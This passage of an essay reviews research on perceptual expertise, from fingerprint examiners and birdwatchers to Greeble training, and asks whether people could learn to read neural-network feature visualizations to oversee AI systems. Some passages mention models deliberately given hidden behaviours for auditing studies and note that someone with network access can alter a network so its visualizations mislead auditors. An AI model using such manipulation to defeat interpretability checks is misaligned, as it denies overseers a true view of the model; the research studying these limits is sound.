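Experts can't describe everything they do, so Roads, Mozer and Busey tried to teach novices the experts' eye movements directly (*Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise*, 2016). A novice looked at a pair of prints while a red spot flashed at the first place an examiner had looked. When the novice looked there, the spot moved to the next place the examiner had looked. Twelve people did this 64 times, using eight pairs of prints, in a session of about 45 minutes.

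Afterwards, their eyes moved more like an examiner's, even on prints they had not practised with. The change was reliable but modest. On new prints, the distributions of distance between their gaze and the experts', before and after training, differed by up to about 10 percentage points. Another twelve people followed the eye movements of novices and did not become more expert-like, so exposure to fingerprints alone does not explain the change.

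A third group followed an examiner's eye movements from a different pair of prints. Their gaze also became somewhat more like an expert's, although the evidence for improvement on new prints was weaker. They may have learned little more than to look at the middle of the print, where the ridges form their main pattern. Roads and colleagues told people to compare the prints but didn't record whether people thought they matched, so the results don't show that looking in the right places made anyone more accurate.

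This method requires experts for trainees to copy, but no one has been shown to be skilled at reading feature visualizations. A course could instead highlight the part of a photograph that a computer has identified as most important to the unit. That would show trainees where to look in the photograph, but not which part of the feature visualization they should have used to find it.

Practice alone does not guarantee quick progress either. For the honours thesis *Developing Fingerprint Examination Expertise using Simultaneous and Sequential Presentations of Interleaved Practice*, Cascun (2020) assigned 19 people to 11 sessions of either one of two kinds of fingerprint training or an unrelated word task. Progress did not differ significantly between the three groups, but with about six people in each, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

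### How far the skill extends

Examiners' skill depends heavily on the normal structure of a fingerprint. Robson and colleagues compared their 44 examiners with 44 novices of the same age, gender and education on two search tasks. One was to find a small fragment within a larger print, and the other was to find the one place where two otherwise identical prints differed. In half of the trials, the experimenters scrambled the print around the target, which destroyed the overall pattern but left the target in place.

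The scores combine speed and accuracy and are measured in standard deviations from the average. When looking for fragments in normal prints, examiners scored 0.42 and novices −0.22. In scrambled prints, they scored −0.06 and −0.15, which is not a significant difference. The same thing happened when they looked for differences. Examiners scored 1.15 and novices 0.30 on normal prints, but they scored −0.65 and −0.81 on scrambled prints.

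The one exception was that examiners were better than novices at finding fragments with useful details even when the print was scrambled, possibly because they could hold those details in mind more easily. But novices did better at finding unremarkable fragments in scrambled prints. This pattern suggests that examiners have a sense of what matters in a fingerprint and where to expect it. A general talent for visual search would not explain the pattern.

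Searston and Tangen (2017) found in *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task* that fingerprint examiners kept their advantage over novices when the task changed, but not when the images showed another class of object. In *The style of a stranger*, Searston and Tangen (2017) asked examiners whether prints from different fingers belonged to the same person, a judgment they don't normally make. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When 5 fingers make a person*, the examiners could do it, but most said they didn't know how, and they were less confident than the novices.

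For feature visualizations, a new unit is the equivalent of a new finger, and an image made by a different method might be the equivalent of a scrambled print. Studies of fingerprint experts give some reason to hope that people can learn to read new units, but less reason to expect the skill to transfer to images made by a different method, since the change can alter the colours, textures and layout that the reader has learned to rely on.

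A course might reduce this problem by varying the images. In *Specific Versus Varied Practice in Perceptual Expertise Training*, Robson, Tangen and Searston (2022) set up a randomised comparison between practising one form of a search task and practising several, with ten hours of practice over two to four weeks. The same design would suit feature visualizations. One group could practise on images made by a single method and another on images made by several, and both could then be tested on images made by a method they had not seen.

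### Courses in comparing faces

Professionals also compare photographs of unfamiliar faces, for example to check whether a suspect is the person in an image. In 2019, Alice Towler and colleagues tested professional courses in this skill and found that the training did little to improve it. Growns and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some existing forensic training is ineffective. They also describe a later six-minute lesson by Towler's team that was more effective than many much longer industry courses.

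For that lesson, the team first worked out which features, such as ears, scars and moles, were linked to expert face examiners' better performance, and then taught novices to look at them. The novices' accuracy rose by 6%, about half of the experts' advantage over novices.

A lesson can fail if it teaches the wrong features. In their first experiment, Growns and colleagues also taught people about rare facial features, including scars, crooked noses and dimples, but this did not improve their ability to compare faces. In a pilot experiment, they added a single slide telling people to look at ears and facial marks, and this version of the training did improve face comparison. Before writing a course on feature visualizations, researchers would need to find out which details help people predict what a unit does.

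In 2022, Growns and colleagues knew of no equivalent test of professional fingerprint courses. The closest was Thompson and colleagues' comparison of nine new trainees with novices.

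## Does skill learned on some birds carry over to others?

People who learn to tell some bird species apart also get somewhat better at telling apart other species in the same family, but not species in a different family. An overseer would depend on this kind of transfer, because no course could cover every unit in a network. Practice with simpler images often transfers even less.

### The puzzle of transfer

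In one standard laboratory task, people see two vertical lines, one above the other, and say whether the top line is shifted to the left or right. They improve a lot with practice. But *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task* explains that if the experimenter turns the display on its side, people do no better than they did before practicing. Psychologists sometimes call this the "curse of specificity". Practice in one part of the visual field also often fails to help in another.

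For decades, researchers took this as a clue to where in the brain the learning happens. Cells in the earliest visual areas each respond to a narrow range of orientations in one small part of the scene. If practice changes those cells, it will not help people see lines at another angle or in another place. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advances in perceptual learning* how this view has weakened as experimenters found ways to make learning transfer. They think both early and later brain areas contribute.

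Learning about natural objects seems to transfer more widely. In *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005) write that expertise in complex objects extends to new examples, while learning with lines and colours is narrow. But complexity alone does not guarantee transfer. *Asymmetric transfer between the learning of the complex stimulus* cites experiments in which practice with faces helped only with the viewpoint or expression that people had practised. It suggests that tasks demanding great precision about a single property encourage overfitting, or learning the details of the training material too closely.

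### What a person might take to a new category

Whether skill transfers depends on what the person has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several kinds of perceptual learning, and each leads to a different expectation about new images.

People may learn to watch for useful features, like the football defenders who watch an opponent's hips. This should help with any new category that differs in the same features, but it may make them worse at other categories because the habit is hard to switch off. In one experiment, people practised searching for certain letters and later had to ignore them, but the letters kept drawing their attention.

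People may also learn to see several parts as a whole, as readers do with the letters of a familiar word. That should help with new images that have the same parts in the same arrangement, but much less if the parts or arrangement change. Consistent with this, the fingerprint examiners lost most of their advantage on scrambled prints.

Another possibility is that people form a prototype, a kind of average of the examples they have seen. A prototype of a great grey owl helps someone recognise the species in a new photograph, but it doesn't help them tell two unfamiliar owl species apart. The narrowest kind of learning is imprinting, in which repeated exposure tunes the visual system to particular images or parts of images. By itself, imprinting should help only with close copies of those images.

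The effect of attention can be put more exactly with a simplified version of reweighting theory, one of the accounts that He and colleagues discuss. Suppose that a viewer judges birds by adding up their features, giving some more weight than others, and that every feature is equally noisy, with a standard deviation of 1. Practice on one pair of species makes the weights match the differences between those species. On a new pair, the viewer's sensitivity is then

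$$d'_{\text{new}} = \|\delta_{\text{new}}\|\cos\theta.$$

Here $\delta_{\text{new}}$ is the vector of average differences between the new species, one per feature. Its length, $\|\delta_{\text{new}}\|$, is the highest $d'$ anyone could reach by weighting these features. $\theta$ is the angle between this vector and the corresponding one for the practised pair.

For example, suppose the practised species differ only in bill length, while the new ones differ by 1.5 standard deviations in both bill length and colour. The best possible $d'$ is about 2.1, but a viewer who looks only at bills gets 1.5. If the new species differ only in colour, the same viewer gets 0. Real learners start with some useful habits, so they rarely do that badly. But the formula shows why "new" is too vague a description of a test, since a new unit could differ from others in the features a reader has learned to use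 or in completely different ones.

### Training that transfers further

Transfer depends partly on difficulty. *Task difficulty and the specificity of perceptual learning* (1997) reports that easy practice carried over to other orientations and positions, while learning from harder practice was more specific to the ones trained. Improvement also began with easy cases and spread to hard ones. People could learn from difficult trials alone only after something had started the learning, and one long look at the image was enough to start it. This is a reason to begin a course with units whose images are obvious, and to give learners plenty of time.

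Jeter, Dosher and colleagues (2009) dispute part of this account in *Task Precision at Transfer Determines Specificity of Perceptual Learning*. They found that transfer depended mainly on how fine a judgement the new task required, not on how hard the training had been. Their result suggests that a trained reader might distinguish two new units that respond to very different things, but fail with two that respond to similar textures. Testing only the easier kind of pair would overstate transfer. Early learning also tends to transfer more readily than learning after long practice on the same thing.

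Training on a second task can also help a skill transfer. In double training, people practise one task in one part of the visual field and a different task in another part. They may then be able to do the first task in the second part, where they never practised it. Nobody seems to have tried this with feature visualizations, but people could practise predicting activations for one set of units and describing the images for another, then try each task on the other set.

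Varied practice can have a similar effect. *Insights into perceptual learning* (Lu, 2026) describes a reanalysis of more than 200,000 trials in which people looked for a small pattern against a background of lines. People who always saw the pattern in the same place did not transfer their skill to a new place, but those for whom it had alternated between two places or been missing from some trials did. In those conditions, images from four to six trials earlier still influenced people's answers. Lu suggests that combining information over a longer period helps the visual system ignore noise specific to one location.

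The two-photograph test has no equivalent of the trials without a pattern. A course could include pairs in which neither photograph activates the unit strongly. This would also make the training more like an overseer's work.

Varied training doesn't always help skill carry over, though. Le Dantec and Seitz (2012), in *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, trained people at 24 locations, and they still did better there than at 12 untrained ones. In *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning*, varying the phase of a pattern (roughly, where its light and dark bands fall) helped the learning carry over, but varying its contrast did not. Researchers would have to test which kind of variation matters for feature visualizations.

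### Owls and wading birds

Tanaka and colleagues tested how far training transfers with natural objects in an experiment that ran for seven consecutive days and began with 28 students. Half learned to identify ten species of owl but labelled every heron, egret or other wading bird "wading bird". The other half learned ten species of wading bird and labelled every owl "owl". Everyone had as many training trials with owls as with wading birds, so the experiment separated the effect of making fine distinctions from that of just seeing many birds.

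On each of the first six days, people practised naming birds, judging whether a label matched a picture, and choosing which of two pictures matched a label. They received feedback on their mistakes. Seven students failed to learn the first six species on the first day and left the study, so the results come from 21 people who learned fairly quickly.

Before and after training, people saw two birds of the same family in quick succession, each for 150 milliseconds, and said whether the birds were the same species. On the photographs used in training, the average $d'$ rose from 1.87 to 4.13 with species-level practice and from 1.66 to 2.21 with family-level practice. The final test also included new photographs and new species.

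| Birds in the final test | After species-level training | After family-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised photographs | 4.13 (98%) | 2.21 (87%) |
| New photographs of practised species | 2.59 (90%) | 1.85 (82%) |
| New species of the same family | 2.07 (85%) | 1.77 (81%) |

These figures are averages of the published scores for owls and wading birds. The percentages are approximate and show how often someone with no response bias would answer correctly.

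The advantage of species-level training was 1.92 on the practised photographs, 0.74 on new photographs of the same species and 0.30 on new species. So about two fifths of the advantage carried over to new photographs, and about a sixth to new species. Much of what people learned was specific to the pictures they had practised on, as it was for the people who practised on chest X-rays.

Transfer to new species was also uneven. For wading birds, species-level training gave a $d'$ of 2.24, compared with 1.87 after family-level training, and the difference was reliable. For owls, the scores were 1.90 and 1.67, a difference that could have been chance. Yet owl training had helped more with new photographs of familiar species. Wading birds may differ from one another in a few features that recur across species, such as bill shape, while telling owls apart may require details particular to each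 species. Tanaka and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also did not test people on the new photographs or new species before training, so the table compares two kinds of training but does not directly show improvement. *A Reevaluation of the Electrophysiological Correlates of Expert Object Processing* (Scott, Tanaka and colleagues, 2006) gave 16 students the same test before and after six days of training. Species-level practice improved $d'$ for practised photographs, new photographs and new species. Family-level practice had no measurable effect. Learning to tell owls apart did not help people tell wading birds apart.

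Scott and colleagues used arbitrary labels such as "Species Y", so people can apparently learn fine distinctions between categories that mean nothing to them beforehand. This is encouraging for feature visualizations, because many units have no obvious name. The brain recordings showed the same pattern as the test scores. A signal that appears about a quarter of a second after an image grew stronger only for the family that people had learned at species level, and it did so for new species in that family too.

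A course for overseers should therefore make people distinguish similar units. Learners who only have to say that a unit responds to "a texture" or "an animal" might look at hundreds of images and gain little. But even good training may have a modest effect on new categories. Six days of practice with birds gave an advantage of 0.30 in $d'$ on new species, while a lesson of about five minutes on rare fingerprint details gave novices roughly 0.2 on new prints. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but telling people which features matter may be more efficient than waiting for them to discover them.

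### What experienced birdwatchers do differently

Most people identify a small brown bird simply as a "bird". *The Expertise of Perception* (Tanaka and Philibert) describes an experiment with bird and dog experts who each had at least ten years' experience. When naming pictures of birds with the first word that came to mind, the bird experts gave a specific name such as "robin" 74% of the time. They also confirmed that a picture showed a robin as quickly as they confirmed that it showed a bird. With dogs, they responded like non-experts. *Studying real-world perceptual expertise* (Shen, Mack and Palmeri, 2014) found the same pattern of response times in a ten-minute online test of 23 birdwatchers.

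Tanaka's students had moved in this direction after six days, but they were still slower to judge whether a picture matched a species label than a family label. Their time for species fell from 1,389 milliseconds on the second day to 746 on the sixth, when the family took them 664.

Bird experts seem to make better use of their peripheral vision than novices do. Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2023) compared 15 experts with 15 novices in *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*. In some trials, a mask followed each person's gaze and hid the part of the bird they were looking at directly. Among the fastest answers, the mask reduced the experts' accuracy less than the novices'. The two groups' eye movements did not differ, so teaching novices to look where experts look, as Roads and colleagues did with fingerprints, might miss part of the skill.

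Earlier experiments by the same team found that experts also rely on colour more than novices do when identifying species, and are quicker to use medium-fine details, such as the markings inside a bird's outline. Relying on these cues could be a problem for someone who learns to recognise a unit from photographs and then has to read synthetic images, which have strange colours and textures.

Birdwatchers' advantage does not extend to every task involving birds. In *Bird expertise does not increase motion sensitivity to bird flight motion*, Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2021) reduced films of flying birds to seven moving dots marking the beak, body and wings. Twenty experts and 20 novices had to distinguish these from scrambled versions, with both masked by other moving dots. The experts were better at matching species in photographs, with a $d'$ of 1.84 compared with 0.78 for the novices,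 but they were not significantly better at detecting flight. Although they had spent years watching birds fly, identifying species had probably not required them to separate a bird's movement from its shape and colour.

Studies of existing experts can't show that practice caused all their skill, because people who are good at noticing small differences may be more likely to take up birdwatching. The training experiments avoid this problem, but as Shen and colleagues point out, weeks of training are only a proxy for years of experience.

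Knowledge about why features matter may carry over to new cases better than skill at recognising them. Tanaka and Philibert describe a study in which children and adults who were experts on dinosaurs could both explain how a long neck would help an animal eat from tall trees. Only the adults could apply the same reasoning to shorebirds and work out that long toes help a bird stand on water plants. A course that explains how the computer makes a feature visualization might help readers interpret images unlike any they have practised with.

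### Mixing, spacing and varying the examples

A course designer has to choose between grouping examples by category and mixing the categories. In 2011, Wahlheim, Dunlosky and Jacoby taught people to recognise families of birds. People learned better when the families were mixed than when they saw all the examples of one family in a row. The advantage grew when they saw the birds in pairs that highlighted the differences between families.

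A benefit from mixing categories makes sense if learners need to know what distinguishes them. Learners who view ten images in a row for a unit that responds to fur can see what those images have in common. If the images alternate with images for a unit that responds to feathers, learners can also see which of the common features fit both units. Mixing also puts more time between examples of the same category, so part of the benefit may come from having to recall a category after a delay.

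Learners often misjudge which schedule works best. In a 2008 experiment by Kornell and Bjork, people studied paintings by several artists and then tried to identify the artists of new paintings. Most did better with artists whose paintings had been mixed with other artists' during study, but most thought that studying each artist's paintings together had worked at least as well. Grouped examples feel easier, probably because their similarity is obvious. A course that adjusted its schedule to suit students' preferences might teach them less.

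Wahlheim, Finn and Jacoby reported in 2012 that repeating the same birds helped people classify those birds, while showing more species from a family helped them classify new species. When people predicted how well they would do on new species, they did not account for the benefit of variety. These results suggest that a course on feature visualizations should show many different images of a unit instead of repeating a few, and that it should be judged by tests rather than by students' opinions.

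Spacing training across days may also help. In *Brief memory reactivations enable generalization of offline visual perceptual learning mechanisms*, short reminders of a visual task on separate days led to much wider learning than training without them. In earlier work, doing all the reminder trials on one day did not bring the same improvement. These studies used simple patterns rather than birds, but short daily sessions would be easy to test.

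### Greebles, or starting from nothing

Feature visualizations are less familiar to people than birds, so training with objects that researchers invented may be a better comparison. The best known of these objects are Greebles, small figures with protruding parts. Greebles are divided into families and two sexes, and individuals within a group differ only slightly in the shapes of their parts.

Gauthier and Tarr introduced Greeble training in 1997. According to Tanaka and Philibert, people trained for ten sessions over two weeks, learning to classify Greebles by family, sex and individual name. By the end, they could identify an individual almost as quickly as its family, a sign of expertise also seen in birdwatchers. If each session lasts about an hour, people need roughly ten hours to learn a new class of objects to this standard.

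The skill carried over to new Greebles with similar parts in a similar arrangement, but not to Greebles with new parts and arrangements. Tanaka and colleagues also cite a later experiment in which trained people needed fewer trials than novices to learn the names of new Greebles. A trained overseer might likewise learn to read a new network faster than a beginner, even if they can't read it immediately. A test of a course should therefore measure both how well people read a new network at first and how quickly they learn to read it.

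The kind of practice also affects which skill people gain. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups trained on another set of invented objects, called Ziggerins. One group learned to tell individual Ziggerins apart and developed behaviour and brain activity like those seen in face recognition. The other group trained in a way that resembled learning letters, and their results looked more like those for reading.

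Ten hours may not be enough for feature visualizations. All Greebles have the same basic body, just as all birds have a bill, wings and legs, so a learner always knows which parts to compare. But two units in the same layer may have nothing in common except the method used to make their images.

It is also unclear how well such training works outside the laboratory. Scienceline (2016) reported that no programme based explicitly on perceptual expertise had yet been used there, and quoted Tanaka asking of laboratory experts, "how do they do in the wild?" Medical students had already learned from perceptual modules by then, but they were tested on selected images, not patients.

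### How far is a new unit from a familiar one?

For feature visualizations, the bird and Greeble experiments suggest a rough scale of transfer.

| What is new to the reader | Closest evidence | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Images for a known unit | New photographs of practised bird species | About two fifths of the training advantage |
| A unit in the same layer | New species of the same bird family | About a sixth, and unreliable for owls |
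| A unit in another layer | A different bird family, or Greebles with new parts | No measurable benefit |
| A unit in another network | No close equivalent | Unknown |

The fractions come from Tanaka and colleagues' experiment and are not predictions. Their students could already tell many species apart before training, whereas novices start with much lower sensitivity to feature visualizations. Novices therefore have more room to improve but less knowledge to build on.

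Reading new images for a known unit is the easiest kind of transfer to hope for, but it would not be enough to inspect a network, because people would still have to learn each unit separately. Tanaka's students learned ten species in six days. At that rate, a single layer of 1,000 units would take 600 days.

The most important test is therefore whether learners can read new units in the same layer. Skill will probably transfer better when the new units differ from one another in ways similar to the practised ones. Someone who has learned to separate fine textures could apply that skill to another texture, but it would help less with a unit that responds to a curve. A course could sample units from across the layer so that learners practise using many kinds of feature.

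Moving to another layer will probably be harder, because early and late layers respond to different things. A reader trained on early layers might know how to compare textures but still miss a distorted wheel. Reading later layers may also depend more on everyday knowledge, so moving from early to late layers could be harder or easier than moving from late to early.

A new network can fall at different points on this scale. Two image classifiers with similar designs and training photographs may have early layers that look much alike, and moving between those layers could be easier than moving from an early to a late layer of the same network. But the reader might have to relearn almost everything for a network that groups objects differently from people, or for images made by a different method.

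## Do feature visualizations carry enough reliable information to be worth learning?

Feature visualizations seem to carry enough information for people to learn something about what activates a unit, and a computer can supply as much practice as they want. The images probably don't carry enough for a reader to certify a network as safe. They show only what activates a unit most strongly, which is part of what it does, and nobody has correct labels for which units are dangerous. If dangerous units are rare, even a very good reader will flag far more safe units than dangerous ones.

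### When a trained eye deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues, and people must get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. The two had expected to disagree, because Klein had studied fire commanders who picked a good plan without comparing options, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals who were wrong.

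Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. More practice won't help people who pick stocks, because the price already reflects any useful public information, which leaves them no such cues to learn.

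Practice can even make people worse if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

### An answer key for activations, but not for danger

A computer can immediately give learners the correct activation for any photograph, but it can't tell them whether a unit will contribute to a harmful behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. Researchers can switch the unit off and see what changes, but only in the situations they think to test. The behaviour may also depend on many units that each look harmless, as Casper and colleagues suspected of the faults they planted.

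The closest we have to a known right answer is a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with language models and found that looking at individual neurons helped an auditor find the behaviour. This is encouraging, but they could compare each altered model with the original, whereas an overseer may have no clean version.

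Experience on the job could mislead an overseer much as it misled the physician. If she flags a network and the company withdraws it, she never finds out whether she was right. If she passes a network and nothing goes wrong for a year, she seems to have been right, but the network may have a fault that hasn't been triggered yet.

Someone who had practised predicting activations for months could become good at it without gaining any skill at judging which units are dangerous, and neither she nor her employer would easily see the limits of her skill. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals are often expert at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

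### Does the network treat these images like photographs?

The case for regular cues is weaker. If a visualization of a network's "cat" unit shows which features of cats the unit responds to, the network should process that image in much the same way as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), the network in the first reading experiments. They visualized units in its last layer because each stands for one known category.

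At each layer, they compared the pattern of activations that two images produced, using a rank correlation. This is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same category, for pairs from different categories, and for photographs paired with a visualization of their own category. Calling the average correlations $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{diff}}$ and $s_{\text{vis}}$, the score for a layer is

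$$S = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that this layer of the network processes the cat visualization like another photograph of a cat. A score of 0 means that it processes the visualization no more like a cat photograph than it would a photograph of a pizza.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The strange colours and textures of synthetic images could explain the low scores in the earliest layers, which respond to those features, but they explain the low scores in later layers less well. The rise at the end is less reassuring than it looks, because the computer made each synthetic image specifically to activate a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations there don't prove that the network processed the two kinds of image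 in the same way.

So an image can activate the cat unit in a way that real cats don't, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the image how the network handles photographs. But the check covered only the last-layer units of one network, with one method of making images. It is weaker evidence about units near the start, which have few layers before them. It also measured the network's response, not a person's, and a person could still see fur in an image that the network processes differently from a photograph.

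Someone with access to a network can also alter it to make its visualizations misleading. Geirhos and colleagues therefore think a regulator shouldn't rely on visualizations to audit a network that somebody else trained.

### What the strongest response can't reveal

Geirhos and colleagues proved that there is a limit to how much a better way of making feature visualizations could help.

Suppose that a reader has perfect images: the one that activates a unit most, the one that activates it least, and the activation for each, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. She wants to predict the activation for some new image. Someone who ignored the images and always guessed halfway between the two values would never be wrong by more than

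$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

According to the theorem, for any rule that turns the images into predictions, there is a possible unit with exactly the same two images for which the rule's worst error is at least this large. So the reader can't be sure of doing better than the person who ignored the images. A second theorem shows that she can't be sure of succeeding even at the easier task of predicting whether the new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum.

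A toy example makes this less mysterious. Take an image with only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a unit that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w x_1 + (1-w) x_2,$$

where $w$ is some number between 0 and 1 that the reader doesn't know. The all-white image always activates this unit most, with a value of 1, and the all-black image always activates it least, with a value of 0. Now show it an image with a white pixel on the left and a black one on the right. The activation is $w$, which could be anything in between, and the two perfect images contain no clue about it. Real images have many thousands of pixels, so they leave much more undetermined.

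Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network, or even that the network was trained in the usual way, doesn't help the reader predict its activation. If she knows that the activation can change only very slowly as the pixels change, she can predict roughly whether it will be high or low. She can predict it exactly only for units so simple that nobody would need a picture, such as one whose output is always the same or is a straight-line function of a single number.

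This result rules out a guarantee that readers will interpret feature visualizations correctly, but a reader can still be right about a particular network. The proof requires only that an awkward unit could exist, not that such units are common. The main theorem also measures the worst error over every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static. Geirhos and colleagues say plainly that feature visualizations are a useful tool.

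We have to measure how often readers are right. Untrained people scored 65% to 82% on the two-photograph test, which is close to the easier task in the theorem, but they scored close to chance when the photographs were less extreme. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other evidence such as natural exemplars. A reader following that advice could suggest that a unit responds to fur, but someone would then have to test that suggestion.

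An interpretation of a feature visualization can make sense and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper describes similar errors in interpretability, where several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. A trainee who confidently finds meaning in images from an untrained network has learned to see things that aren't there.

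### Units with more than one meaning

Cues would also be irregular if a single unit responded to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception-V1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to argue that neurons are the wrong thing to study. If the visualization shows only a cat, even a skilled reader cannot learn from it that the neuron also responds to cars. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers thought such neurons were widespread.

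Nick Cammarata disputes that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence. When positive and negative activations are counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained. By comparison, in a 2023 study that rated a small language model's neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0.

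Cammarata thinks most of the apparent muddle comes from neurons growing the way a tree branch sprouts smaller branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still matter.

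Cammarata blames Inception-V1's design for its confusing late layers, and reports that with ordinary improvements to that design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last of these layers become easy to interpret. If so, the early reading experiments used an unusually confusing network, and their scores may understate how well people could read a better-designed one.

But Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested newer networks too, and untrained people found none of them easier to read than GoogLeNet. Both results could be right. An experienced researcher with good tools found Cammarata's neurons easy to interpret, whereas the crowd workers had a few images and a few minutes, and the networks were different. Showing the improved version of Inception-V1 to non-experts would be a simple test, but nobody seems to have done it.

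A neuron can respond to inputs that seem unrelated and still have a single effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons in language models and what those neurons contribute to the output. One neuron responds to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

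This is good news for interpretability but only partly good for readers of feature visualizations, because a feature visualization shows what activates a unit, not what the unit then does. For example, an automated description of when the "John" neuron activates didn't mention John. A picture of the neuron's inputs, if one could be made for text, would probably also look like two unrelated meanings.

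Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If image classifiers work the same way, a reader who understands only a unit's strong responses understands most of its influence. Unfortunately, people with feature visualizations performed close to chance on photographs at the 99th percentile, which is well inside that range.

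Tigges and colleagues also found that short written descriptions let an AI judge predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy in the same way as choosing between two photographs from opposite extremes.

### What is in the picture and what causes the response

Natural exemplars, the usual remedy for a doubtful visualization, can also mislead. In a vision transformer, information flows between the patches of an image, so a feature can be most active at one patch because of something in another. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature they labelled "Despair". It was most active on a patch of background floor, but the activation was caused by a frowning face together with spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

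To check which patches were responsible, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches back one at a time. The activation recovered faster when they added the patches their method identified as causes than when they added the patches where the feature was most active. They also inspected 100 features per layer and found that such displaced features were scarce in the early layers but reached about 14% at layer 22, though they admit that this inspection was subjective. By that estimate, a reader who looked where the heatmap was brightest would be looking in the wrong place for about one feature in seven at that layer.

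Finding where in an image a feature responds may not be enough to identify its meaning either. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show pairs of features with nearly identical natural exemplars and heatmaps but different meanings. For example, one may respond to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. The researchers distinguish such features by turning one up or down inside the network and converting the result back into an image. In one case, the exemplars suggested that a feature represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the bird's pose or flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which resolved the ambiguity in favor of the feathers.

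They then tested how well different kinds of evidence predict which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. An AI model made the predictions, so the scores don't measure how well people would do, but they give some idea of how much information the evidence contains.

| Evidence shown | Bird photographs | General photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
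| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Both, plus images with the feature turned up and down | 74.8% | 76.2% |

These figures cover one of the two networks and two of the four image collections that Gu and colleagues tested. Across all eight combinations of network and collection, adding weakly activating images raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, and adding the altered images raised it by about 1 more.

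There is also no reliable way yet to pick out the readable features in advance. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several automatic measures of how interpretable sparse autoencoder features are and found that the measures mostly disagreed. Two course designers who used different measures to choose training material might therefore get quite different sets of features.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

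In the hip X-ray experiments, half of the images showed a fracture. An overseer looking for dangerous units may check hundreds without seeing one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

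Part of the reason is response bias. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less willing to say that a target is present when targets are rare, so they make fewer false alarms and fewer correct detections. They also decide sooner that there is nothing to find, after looking at fewer objects. By Landy's standard, some of this caution is sensible unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

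Professional training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners, who both look for rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets in airport baggage well below 1% too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not explain all of those misses.

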